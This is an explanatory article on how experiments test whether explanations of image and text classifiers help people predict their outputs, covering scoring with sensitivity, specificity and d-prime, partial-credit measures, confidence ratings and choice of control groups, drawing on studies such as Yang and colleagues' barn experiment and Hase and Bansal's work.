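# Measuring whether explanations help people predict a classifier

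## What does it mean to have an accurate mental model of a classifier?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It might sort photographs of dogs by breed, film reviews into positive and negative, or rows of census data into incomes above and below $50,000. Most modern classifiers learn their rule from large collections of labelled examples, and the rule is usually too large and complicated for anyone to read. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) therefore build explanations, which are displays or texts that convey something about how the classifier arrived at an output, and they often claim that these help people understand the classifier. Experimenters commonly test this claim by asking people to predict what the classifier will output and checking whether an explanation makes their predictions more accurate.

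*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the public ImageNet photo collection, labels a photograph of a barn with a weathervane "flagpole". Participants see the photograph and two category names, and have to pick the one the classifier chose.

Experimenters have several ways to explain such an output:

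- Training examples are cases from the data that the classifier learned from, such as two barns and two flagpoles, which show what belongs in each category.
- A saliency map is an overlay that marks the parts of an image that most affected the output; on the barn photograph it marks the weathervane more strongly than the building.
- Feature weights are numbers for how far each part of the input, such as a word in a review, pushed the output towards one category or another.
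- Edited inputs show a small change that flips the output, for instance the few words that turn a "positive" review into a "negative" one.
- Written reasons are sentences that justify the output, and nowadays a language model usually produces them.

### Why prediction became the test

A mental model is a person's working idea of how something behaves. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) applies the term, which comes from cognitive psychology, to a user's understanding of an AI system. Someone who has watched ResNet-50 classify pictures may believe that it goes by overall shape, or that thin vertical objects confuse it. An experimenter can learn of these beliefs only from what the person says or does. Asking people directly may give misleading answers, because they often overestimate how well they understand complex systems.

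Hoffman and colleagues list eleven methods for eliciting a mental model, including interviews, card sorting, diagrams and prediction. For XAI, they wanted a quick method whose data researchers can easily score. Prediction does well on both counts. The experimenter already has the classifier's output for every test item and can score predictions against it, whether the explanation was a heat map or a paragraph of text. To score a diagram or an interview, the experimenter needs an expert account of how the classifier works, and for a large neural network there may be no agreed account.

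According to *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), a person who understands a classifier should be able to "predict the predictor". *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) similarly states that people understand a model's rules if the rules they have inferred let them predict its output correctly.

Much of the practical push came from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which ran a four-year explainable AI programme from May 2017. The programme was intended for people who need to know what a system will do next, such as an intelligence analyst who must sort its real finds from its false alarms, or an operator who must decide which missions to give an autonomous vehicle. In slides for prospective bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) listed the user's mental model separately from satisfaction, task performance, trust and the ability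 to correct the system. Under "mental model" he put five items, one of which was "'What will it do' prediction". In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) reduced the five to understanding of the system and the ability to predict its behaviour "in new situations". The situations must be new because a person can memorise old outputs without having a mental model. One of the programme's eleven developer teams, at Rutgers University, worked on Bayesian Teaching, the method used to choose examples in the barn experiment.

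### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Most later studies start from the definitions in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers judged interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and they sorted the alternatives by cost. In the most expensive evaluations, doctors make real diagnoses with the system's help. The cheapest involve no people, and researchers instead measure a formal property, such as the length of a rule list. In between, lay people do simplified tasks, which include predicting a classifier's output.

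In **forward simulation**, a person sees an input *x* and an explanation, and predicts the classifier's output *f(x)*. The prediction is correct if it equals *f(x)*, whatever the true category of *x*. The classifier labels the barn photograph "flagpole", so "flagpole" is the correct prediction.

**Counterfactual simulation** now means predicting a classifier's output on an edited input. In the original task, proposed by Doshi-Velez and Kim, people see an input, its output and an explanation, and say what would have to change for the classifier to give a different output. Open-ended answers like these are hard to collect in quantity, so Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had the experimenter edit the input *x* to make *x′*. The person, who has seen *x*, *f(x)* and the explanation, then predicts *f(x′)*. Recent work on language models keeps this form. In *Not All Explanations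 Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts the new answer, first without the explanation and then with it. The difference between the two attempts measures the explanation's contribution.

Another difficulty with written reasons is that they may have no bearing on the edited case. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives the example of a model that answers "no" when asked whether a monkey would outlive a human, with the reason that humans live about 80 years. Judges decide whether the reason implies an answer to a related question. If it doesn't, that question does not count toward the score.

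Hase and Bansal also changed the forward test. Some explanations state the predicted probability of each category, so a person who sees one alongside the test item can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore attached explanations only to a set of learning examples and tested people on new inputs. Studies still differ on this point. Yang and colleagues, for example, laid their saliency maps over the test image.

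An explanation method can affect forward and counterfactual simulation differently. In Hase and Bansal's study, 32 students predicted the outputs of classifiers of film reviews and census incomes. One method, which shows the stored case most similar to the input, raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on counterfactual items and lowered it by 2.6 points on forward ones, though the drop was well within the noise. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found a more systematic difference. Robust explanations, which change little when the input changes little, worked best for counterfactual simulation. For forward simulation, the best explanations were those that track the model closely or mention few features, and the short ones did best under time pressure. Researchers who claim that an explanation "improves understanding" should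 therefore name the task they tested.

Both tasks measure what researchers call **simulatability**, or how well someone can predict a model's outputs. The word also has an older, stricter sense. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. By that standard, a small decision tree is simulatable but ResNet-50 is not. Lipton added that a deep enough tree or a long enough rule list also fails, and may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the strict sense and therefore caps the depth of its decision trees. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, use the looser sense, which requires correct predictions but, unlike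 Lipton's, no access to the model's mechanism.

### Two questions that look like one

Researchers can ask a person what the barn photograph shows and what the classifier will output for it. The correct answers are "barn" and "flagpole", so someone who answers "barn" to both has identified the picture correctly but mispredicted the classifier. The share of correct answers to the first question is the person's own-label accuracy. The share of correct answers to the second is their prediction accuracy, which Yang and colleagues call fidelity.

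The two questions are easy to confuse because they have the same answer whenever the classifier is right. A person who knows barns and nothing about ResNet-50 will predict it correctly on every barn it recognises, so the person's score depends heavily on how many of the classifier's errors the experimenter includes. Yang and colleagues found that people without explanations tend to assume the classifier will answer as they would, which they call belief projection. The barn photograph is informative because that assumption is wrong for it. Such cases also matter outside the laboratory, because Lipton observes that handing over control does no extra harm if a model errs where people err, whereas a model that errs on inputs people find easy may always benefit from human supervision.

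Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, showed 149 people 60 photographs in three blocks of 20. For each photograph, participants said whether it had to do with baseball, then predicted whether a classifier would label it as baseball. Those who saw only the photographs got about 98% of their own labels right. They correctly predicted the classifier's label for an average of only 12.0 photographs in the first block, 13.4 in the second and 12.8 in the third, even though they learned its output after every trial. The classifier was right on 14 photographs in each block, so a participant who always predicted the correct label would have beaten those averages.

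From the second block on, a second group also saw the four images closest to the test photograph in the classifier's internal features. By the last block, this group predicted 14.3 out of 20 correctly, but its own-label accuracy had fallen from 98.9% to 93.4%. If participants had been asked only "is this baseball?", the extra images would have appeared harmful.

### What prediction leaves out

Simulatability is weaker evidence of understanding than Hase and Bansal claim. They value it because it "indicates that a person understands why a model produces the outputs it does". But Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited or even wrong, and another in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting it. They call prediction a "quick window" into a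 mental model and recommend that researchers use it alongside at least one other method.

Poché and colleagues report a recent and rather extreme case, using language models in place of people. They gave the models a description of a text-classification task and the category names, but no explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs. On several datasets, the models still predicted more than 70% of the outputs correctly. The classifier had mislabeled half of the test texts, so giving the true category every time would have scored only 50%. Presumably any reader is likely to misclassify some texts in the same way, which would let the models score well without any information about the particular classifier.

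A person can also score poorly despite knowing something important about the classifier. Suppose a classifier labels every animal in snow a wolf and every other animal by an unknown rule, and one test photograph in ten has snow in it. A person who knows the snow rule and guesses between "wolf" and "husky" on the rest will average 55%. That score would be hard to distinguish from chance in a small study, even though the snow rule may be the most useful thing to know about this classifier.

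Free-text accounts reveal people's reasons for a prediction, and Hoffman and colleagues recommend that every prediction task collect them, along with a confidence rating. In Glasgow and colleagues' study, one of the better predictors wrote that the field and the players' uniforms had turned out to matter more than bats and gloves, which a score out of 20 could not have shown. Analysing these accounts was laborious because participants left about 8,000 comments, which the researchers coded with 46 tags.

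Experimenters can also plant a bias in a classifier and see who finds it. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, lists detecting bias or discrimination among the measures in use. This measure gives full credit to someone who finds the bias, such as a rule based on snow, but can predict little else about the classifier. It is also less informative about ordinary use, where nobody has warned users to look for a fault.

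Another test is to show people explanations of two classifiers and ask which one will do better on new cases. This resembles a buyer's decision, but people may need to notice only one telling difference to answer correctly. Doshi-Velez and Kim list a different kind of forced choice, in which people pick the better of two explanations. This records a preference but doesn't directly measure what they have learned.

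Prediction remains the most common measure of how accurate a person's mental model is. Satisfaction is easier to measure but may not track prediction accuracy: Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them on counterfactual items. Even random examples show a newcomer what the categories look like, so a study that compares well-chosen examples only with no examples cannot show that the selection helped. In Yang and colleagues' data, familiarity with the categories raised prediction accuracy where ResNet-50 was right and lowered it where ResNet-50 was wrong. On a test where the classifier makes few errors, a person who knows dogs can therefore score well without understanding the dog classifier.

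## How is a person's prediction of the classifier scored?

In the barn experiment by Yang and colleagues, the classifier was wrong by design on two test images out of three. This affects every result of the experiment.

### The barn experiment in full

Yang and colleagues recruited 656 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded 25 who spent less than a second per trial. The remaining 631 each predicted 150 outputs. The experiment took about 15 minutes, or roughly six seconds per trial.

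Yang and colleagues told participants that a robot had learned to classify images but "sometimes makes mistakes", which understated its failure rate of two in three. Participants never learned whether a prediction was correct, so they could not discover from experience how often the robot was wrong.

The robot was ResNet-50 with a modified final layer, which the researchers needed for choosing examples. They took 100 ImageNet categories: some the classifier handled well, some it handled badly, and some it easily confused with either. They then drew 50 images from those categories that the classifier had labelled correctly and 100 that it had labelled incorrectly. One of the two options was always the true category. The other was the classifier's answer if it was wrong, or a category it often confused with the true one if it was right. Anyone who expected the robot to make a mistake therefore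 had only one option to pick.

The experiment varied three things:

- The categories had either their real names, such as "Border terrier" and "Norwich terrier", or the generic labels "Category A" and "Category B".
- Participants saw either no examples or four training images, two from each category. These were helpful examples, from which a simulated learner would reach the classifier's answer, or random ones, which ranged from helpful to misleading.
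- Participants saw either no saliency maps or a map for every photograph. The maps came in two styles, one with colours from red to blue and one that blurred the unimportant parts.

Yang and colleagues left out generic labels without examples, because participants could only have guessed. Of the remaining 15 conditions, the three without examples had 65 to 76 participants each, and the others had 33 to 38 each.

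### Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity

Yang and colleagues reported prediction accuracy over all 150 trials and separately for two groups of images. **Sensitivity** is prediction accuracy on the 50 images that the classifier got right, and **specificity** is prediction accuracy on the 100 that it got wrong. The barn photograph counts towards specificity because the classifier got it wrong.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues calculated the scores of three hypothetical participants on 150 images, of which the classifier got 50 right and 100 wrong. A random guesser predicts about half of each group correctly, for a score of 50%. A perfect predictor scores 100%. A perfect labeller can name every image correctly but knows nothing about the classifier and assumes it will give the same answers. This participant correctly predicts all 50 of the classifier's successes and none of its 100 errors,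 for a score of 33%.

A contrarian would also recognise every picture but always pick the other category. This person would wrongly predict all 50 of the classifier's successes and correctly predict all 100 of its errors, scoring 67% while knowing nothing about the classifier except that it is unreliable.

The main comparison was between two groups who saw the real category names. The 76 people in the label-only condition saw only the photograph and the names. The other 66 also saw helpful examples and saliency maps.

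| | Prediction accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Perfect predictor | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Perfect labeller who projects beliefs | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| Contrarian | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| Label-only group | 49.83% | 85.26% | 32.54% |
| Group with helpful examples and maps | 55.04% | 78.90% | 43.98% |

The label-only group correctly predicted the classifier's output on 85% of the cases it got right but only a third of the cases it got wrong. This difference shows that they weren't guessing at random, even though their overall accuracy was similar to that of random guessing. Yang and colleagues conclude that they were mostly projecting their own beliefs onto the classifier.

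The explanations raised accuracy by about five percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals, 48.83% to 50.84% without explanations and 52.58% to 57.48% with them, don't overlap. Specificity rose by 11.4 points and sensitivity fell by 6.4. Yang and colleagues call the loss of sensitivity "minor" and say it was not enough to offset the gain in specificity. That is true of their test, but in a test with fewer classifier errors, the loss could have outweighed the gain. Even with explanations, the group scored about 12 points below the contrarian.

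Many experimenters still report a single accuracy figure. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted whether an AI would put a time series in "Class A" or "Class B", and the main outcome was the share of predictions that matched the AI's answers. Participants saw the AI's answer after every training trial but not during the test. This feedback lets people learn how the AI behaves, including how often it gives each answer, which Yang and colleagues' participants could not find out.

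The experimenter also has to choose what to score predictions against. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) scored predictions about edited inputs twice, once against the AI's output and once against the explanation's. These outputs can differ when the explanation is a simplified model of the AI, such as a short list of rules. Someone who follows the rules correctly will mispredict the AI wherever the outputs differ, and that error comes from the explanation.

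### The mix of test items

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two rates. If the classifier is right on a share *p* of the test items, then

accuracy = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × specificity.

Yang and colleagues used *p* = 1/3. The figures below are rough estimates of what would have happened with other mixes, calculated from their published rates. Yang and colleagues do not report them.

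| Share of items the classifier gets right | Label-only | Helpful examples and maps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 50.1% | 55.6% | +5.5 points |
| 50% | 58.9% | 61.4% | +2.5 points |
| 64% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 0 |
| 90% | 80.0% | 75.4% | −4.6 points |

The explanations improve people's predictions by 11.44 points on items the classifier gets wrong and worsen them by 6.36 points on items it gets right, so the two effects cancel out when the classifier is right on about 64% of the items. If the classifier were more accurate than that, the same explanations would appear to make prediction worse overall, even though their effects on errors and successes hadn't changed. Glasgow and colleagues' baseball classifier was right on 70% of the photographs, and at that accuracy Yang and colleagues' explanations would have lowered their readers' overall score by about one point.

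The top row differs slightly from the published 49.83% and 55.04%, probably because Yang and colleagues estimated each percentage with a separate regression. A more serious caveat is that the calculation assumes people would behave the same way whatever the mix. That is fairly plausible for this experiment because nobody received feedback, so nobody could have noticed that the robot was doing better. People would probably adjust if they received feedback.

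If the classifier is right on half the test items and wrong on the other half, the random guesser, the perfect labeller and the contrarian all score 50%, so a higher score has to come from something other than blanket trust or blanket suspicion. Hase and Bansal balanced their test items this way. But few people would use a classifier that is wrong half the time. A test of how well users would predict a classifier in daily use should have the same error rate as daily use. With a classifier that is 90% accurate, the perfect labeller would then score 90%, well above both of Yang and colleagues' groups.

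The two kinds of misprediction are also not always equally bad. Someone who checks a medical classifier's output may be willing to doubt several correct results to catch one wrong one. If researchers publish sensitivity and specificity separately, readers can apply their own mix of correct and wrong results and decide how serious each kind of misprediction is.

### Better at spotting errors, or readier to expect them?

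With explanations, people predicted errors more often, which raised their scores on images the classifier got wrong and lowered their scores on images it got right. They may have become better at telling which images the classifier would get wrong, or they may just have become more suspicious of it in general, in which case they had learned very little about how it works.

Psychologists separate these possibilities with signal detection theory. According to Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, it can be applied wherever people have to tell two types of stimuli apart. Here the two types are images that the classifier gets wrong and images that it gets right. A hit is a trial on which the participant expects an error and the classifier makes one. A false alarm is a trial on which the participant expects an error and the classifier is right. The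 hit rate is therefore the same as specificity, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus sensitivity. Two formulas then give the person's discrimination, *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), and their response bias, *c*:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A *d′* of zero means that the person expects errors just as often where the classifier is right as where it is wrong, and higher values mean better discrimination. A positive *c* means that the person is reluctant to expect errors, and *c* falls as they become more willing. (Confusingly, many writers call *d′* "sensitivity", but it is not the sensitivity in the table above.)

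The label-only group had a hit rate of 32.54% and a false-alarm rate of 14.74%. These convert to z-scores of −0.45 and −1.05, so *d′* was about 0.60. With explanations, the rates were 43.98% and 21.10%, or z-scores of −0.15 and −0.80, so *d′* was about 0.65. Discrimination barely changed, but *c* fell from 0.75 to 0.48.

If the label-only group had kept its *d′* and only become as suspicious as the group shown explanations, its specificity would have been about 43% and its sensitivity about 78%, close to the results with explanations. On Yang and colleagues' mix of items, this shift accounts for about 4.5 of the 5.5 points gained. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a greater readiness to expect errors, on a test where the classifier was wrong twice as often as it was right.

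Another index, *A′*, gives much the same result. It measures discrimination on a scale from 0.5 (none) to 1 (perfect), and *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses it to study explanations in recommender systems. Yang and colleagues' groups score 0.69 without explanations and 0.70 with them.

The saliency maps seem to have caused much of the shift. Across all 631 participants, Yang and colleagues compared those who saw maps with those who did not. The maps raised the log odds of expecting an error by 0.43 where the classifier was wrong and by 0.56 where it was right. If the maps had helped people pick out the errors, the increase would have been larger where the classifier was wrong. Helpful examples, by contrast, improved predictions over random ones mainly where the classifier was right.

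Greater suspicion still has some value, since Yang and colleagues set out to correct belief projection. Going by the published rates, the explanations raised the share of trials on which people expected an error from about 27% in the label-only group to about 36%, closer to the true figure of 67%. But a sentence giving the robot's error rate might have raised it as much, without any examples or maps.

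The experiment has another ambiguity that *d′* cannot resolve, because nobody asked participants what they thought the pictures showed. A person who mistakes a silky terrier for a Yorkshire terrier, and predicts "Yorkshire terrier", seems to expect the classifier to make an error, but is only expecting it to give the answer they believe is right. This may partly explain why the label-only group correctly predicted a third of the classifier's errors, when the perfect labeller would have predicted none. Yang and colleagues use the true category as a stand-in for what participants believed, which is more reasonable for barns than for terriers.

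Training can improve discrimination without changing bias much. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026), the training session contained 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, so the researchers calculated both measures to check whether analysts had merely learned to answer "AI-generated" more often. Discrimination rose by 0.36, while bias shifted towards "AI-generated" by only 0.12, which was not statistically significant. For the barn experiment, the same calculation gives a rise in *d′* of about 0.06 and a shift in bias of 0.27.

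*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Participants saw a classifier's outputs and rated how correct they were. Some were also shown similar cases chosen by an ordinary nearest-neighbour method, and others were shown cases chosen by a feature-guided method. The feature-guided group gave misclassified items lower ratings on average (2.49 against 2.83) and correctly classified items nearly the same ratings (4.33 against 4.35). However, participants were judging outputs they had already seen, which is easier than predicting them, and the comparison was between two kinds of explanation, not between an explanation and none.

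### A caveat about group averages

The *d′* values for the barn experiment come from group rates. Morey and colleagues (2008) show that calculating *d′* from results averaged over people or items distorts it, however much data there is. Suppose one person is reluctant to expect errors, with a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 6.7%, and another is quick to expect them, with rates of 93.3% and 50%. Each has a *d′* of 1.5, but their average rates of 71.7% and 28.3% give a *d′* of only about 1.15.

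Averaging across participants could lower *d′* more for the group with explanations and hide some real improvement, because Yang and colleagues found that people differed more from one another with explanations than without. The published percentages may be less affected than simple averages would be, because they appear to come from regressions that allow for differences between participants. But those regressions did not allow for differences between images, which ranged from easy to nearly impossible.

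Calculating *d′* separately for each participant doesn't fully solve the problem either. A participant who predicts no errors on the 50 successes has a false-alarm rate of zero, for which *z* is infinite, so the researcher has to adjust the rate by some rule of thumb. Morey and colleagues recommend a hierarchical model, which estimates *d′* together with the differences between people and between items. Until someone fits one to the individual answers, 0.60 and 0.65 are best taken as a rough sign that discrimination did not change much.

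### How wrong was the prediction?

All of these measures treat a prediction as either right or wrong. This is natural when there are two options, but it discards information when there are many. If people could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet categories, nearly every prediction on a hard image would be wrong, and a person who almost understood the classifier would score the same as one who had no idea.

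When almost everyone fails or almost everyone succeeds at a prediction, right-or-wrong scoring leaves little room for an explanation to make a difference. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*. They asked 86 people to predict four moves by a program playing an enlarged form of noughts and crosses, with 36 squares and four in a row to win. Ten people got the first move right, three the second, three the third and 80 the fourth. Right-or-wrong scores did not differ significantly between the eight groups, which had seen different combinations of explanations.

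They give partial credit based on how the program valued the predicted square. Before each move, the program estimates the value of every square, which is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing if it moves there. **Loss in value** is the value of the square the program chose minus the value of the square the participant predicted. **Loss in rank** is the number of places between those two squares when all the squares are ranked by value. For the first prediction, the best square had a value of 0.2118 and the second-best 0.2009, so a person who picked the second-best lost 0.0109. For the second prediction, the gap between the top two squares was wider, so a person who picked the second-best lost 0.0427, about four times as much. The loss in rank was one place both times.

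According to Koujalgi and colleagues, the method also works for classifiers that give each category a probability. Suppose ResNet-50 gave the barn photograph a probability of 0.50 for "flagpole", 0.45 for "barn" and almost nothing for "goldfish". A person who predicted "barn" would lose 0.05, and one who predicted "goldfish" would lose nearly 0.50. With only two options, loss in rank is the same as right-or-wrong scoring. Loss in value would still penalise wrong predictions more when the classifier gave its output a higher probability, but Koujalgi and colleagues don't expect their measures to add much to two-choice tests.

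The benefits have been modest so far. Loss in rank produced one significant result, on the first move. People who had seen one pair of explanations chose squares ranked an average of 15 places below the program's choice, compared with about 11 for people who had seen no explanation. The *p*-value was 0.042, which is weak evidence in a study with four predictions and several ways of scoring them. Koujalgi and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment, in which 124 people predicted 14 decisions by a program that had four options each time, and found no significant differences with either the old scoring or the new. They say it is "unclear" whether their techniques are good enough. Some of the extreme scores were genuine, because the fourth move won the game and nearly everyone could see it.

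Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025), in *Loss in Value*, learned more from the measure by looking at individual predictions. They compared two versions of the explanations for a similar game, with 69 participants and 17 predictions. In plots of the results, they could see a difference between the versions on one prediction with right-or-wrong scoring and on six with loss in value. The revised version had a new display of the program's top five options for its previous move. On three of the six predictions, the game had continued much as before, and the list was a good guide. On the other three, the latest move had changed the situation, and people who relied on the old list went wrong. More than a third of those who had the display commented that it was useful. Because the researchers found the six differences by looking through plots of 17 predictions, some may be due to chance.

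One drawback of partial credit is that it can hide belief projection. A good player will tend to choose squares that the program also rates highly, even if they know nothing about the program. Likewise, in the invented example above, the person who answers "barn" because the picture shows a barn loses only 0.05. Right-or-wrong scoring counts this answer as a failure, and this kind of failure shows that someone is projecting. Graded scores are therefore most useful alongside sensitivity and specificity, especially where the true answer is often the classifier's second choice.

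### Confidence ratings

Loss in value reflects how far the classifier scored its answer above the alternatives. Researchers can also ask how sure the participant was. Koujalgi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bondi and colleagues in which people answered on a five-point scale from "definitely not present" to "definitely present". The two measures can differ, since a person can be very sure of a prediction even when the classifier scored the options almost equally.

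If participants give their confidence as a probability, the experimenter can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the predicted answer occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A person who is 90% sure that the classifier will answer "flagpole" scores 0.01 if it does and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. An explanation could improve this score without changing the number of correct predictions, by making people less sure of the predictions that turn out to be wrong. That would be useful to someone deciding when to check a classifier's work.

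Confidence ratings help with signal detection as well. A plain two-way choice gives only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate per person, so the usual formula for *d′* requires assuming that the two underlying bell curves are equally wide. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes this assumption when it applies *d′* to a different question, whether people accept an AI's correct advice and reject its wrong advice. With a five-point scale, the researcher can calculate both rates at each of the four cut-offs between the points and check whether the assumption holds.

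Koujalgi and colleagues chose not to score people on speed, because that would penalise those who like to go through all the information before deciding. They consider certainty much more promising but have not yet combined it with loss in value.

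## What should people who see explanations be compared with?

A person who predicts 76% of a classifier's outputs may have learned from explanations, from watching the classifier, or from neither. To find out which, the experimenter needs a second group whose experience differs in only one respect.

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested how well 280 people could predict a system that answers questions about photographs. The system picks each answer from a list of 1,000, so it is a classifier with 1,000 categories. Some participants predicted whether the system would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. Each person saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 photographs, 50 for training and 50 for the test.

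People who learned the result after every training item later predicted the system's exact answer 51% of the time, compared with 21% for people who received no feedback. In the other task, feedback raised accuracy from about 63% to 76%. None of these people saw an explanation. They had learned patterns in the system's behavior, for instance that it often answers "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph shows.

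Other groups received the same feedback plus an explanation, either a saliency map or a bar chart showing the system's confidence in its five most likely answers, which were unnamed. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of people who received feedback alone. If Chandrasekaran and colleagues had compared these groups only with people who received neither feedback nor explanations, the explanations would have seemed to produce gains of roughly 13 and 30 points.

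### Choosing a comparison group

A difference in prediction accuracy means something different for each comparison group:

| What the comparison group sees | What a difference from the group with explanations reflects |
|---|---|
| The input alone, without category names | Everything else on the display: names, examples and explanations together |
| The input and the category names (label-only) | Examples and explanations together, beyond what people already know about the categories |
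| The same examples and outputs, without explanations | What the explanation adds to watching the classifier |
| Random examples | The choice of examples, since both groups see members of each category |
| Misleading examples | How far examples can sway people, for better or worse |
| The same display with generic labels | What people gain from the names, and so from prior knowledge of the categories |
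| A placebo, with the form of an explanation but no information about the classifier | The information in the explanation, apart from any extra attention that a display attracts |

In a two-choice test, people who see only the input can do no better than guess, so that comparison is rarely worth running. A label-only group is a better comparison, but it doesn't show whether the examples or the explanations made the difference. The most direct way to test whether an explanation adds anything is to give both groups the same examples and outputs, and only one group the explanations.

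Comparing helpful examples with misleading ones makes the helpful ones look better than they are. Suppose people score 60% with no examples, 65% with helpful ones and 45% with misleading ones. The helpful examples beat the misleading ones by 20 points, but 15 of those points come from the misleading examples lowering scores.

A placebo group, which sees meaningless maps, addresses a different problem. People may look harder at a picture when it comes with a map, whatever the map marks. If so, even a meaningless map could improve their predictions, and researchers who compared real maps only with plain pictures would attribute that improvement to the explanation.

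### When two controls disagree

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* included both a placebo group and a group that saw no explanation. The placebo was a map of the parts of an image that tend to catch the eye, computed without using the classifier. In each of three sessions, participants saw five images with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its outputs for seven new images without seeing explanations for them.

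In one task, ResNet-50 had labelled foxes as either "kit fox" or "red fox", and half of the labels were wrong. In the last session, people without explanations predicted 58.8% of the outputs correctly. People who had trained with Grad-CAM, a common type of saliency map, predicted 54.1%, and the placebo group predicted 48.5%. Grad-CAM seems to help by 5.6 points when compared with the placebo, but to hurt by 4.7 points when compared with no explanation.

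Both differences are too small to rely on. Each is less than half an image per person on a seven-image test, and the eight groups in this task did not differ significantly. But a real effect could also change direction depending on the comparison. A map may distract people from the image, and its information may only partly make up for that. People shown the map would then do better than people shown a placebo, which distracts without informing, but worse than people shown only the image. Someone deciding whether to show users a map needs the comparison with no explanation, while the placebo comparison is more useful to researchers who want to know why a map helps.

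The choice of control matters less when an explanation has a large effect. In another task, the classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the background. By the last session, people who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84.1% of its outputs, compared with 62.9% for people without explanations and 61.4% for the placebo group.

The study also concludes that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but this conclusion is less certain. Across all three sessions, the placebo group scored about 5% below the group without explanations on wolves and 6% below it on foxes, but 2% above it on a third task with leaves.

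People who see explanations can also be compared with people who get a simpler kind of help. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), people had to work out which attributes of artificial images mattered to a classifier. The comparison group saw a simple display built only from the classifier's outputs. People who saw either of two state-of-the-art explanation methods did not do significantly better than this group, although they might have done better than people with no help.

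### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Hase and Bansal set out to separate the effect of explanations from everything else. They ran 39 tests in person, ten of them with students who came back for a second test with new data and a new kind of explanation. The students gave 2,166 predictions, and each test used one of five methods:

- LIME imitates the classifier near one input with a simple weighted sum, and shows the five chosen features with their weights.
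- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the classifier very probably gives the same output.
- The prototype method shows the most similar stored case and the features that matter most to the similarity.
- The decision-boundary method edits the input one step at a time until the output flips.
- The composite method combines the other four.

The forward test had four stages:

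1. Students studied 16 examples with their true categories and the classifier's outputs.
2. They predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again, without explanations.

In the counterfactual test, students saw up to 32 inputs with their outputs and predicted the output for an edited version of each. They then repeated this with explanations of the original outputs. About half of the edits changed the output, so students could not do well by always predicting the original output. The even mix of correct and wrong outputs in the forward test served the same purpose.

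Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted 62.67% of the outputs for film reviews and 70.74% for census incomes. The table below gives the change afterwards in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Film reviews | Census incomes | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
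| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only two gains were significant: LIME's on census incomes (*p* = .014) and the prototype method's on counterfactual tests (*p* = .032).

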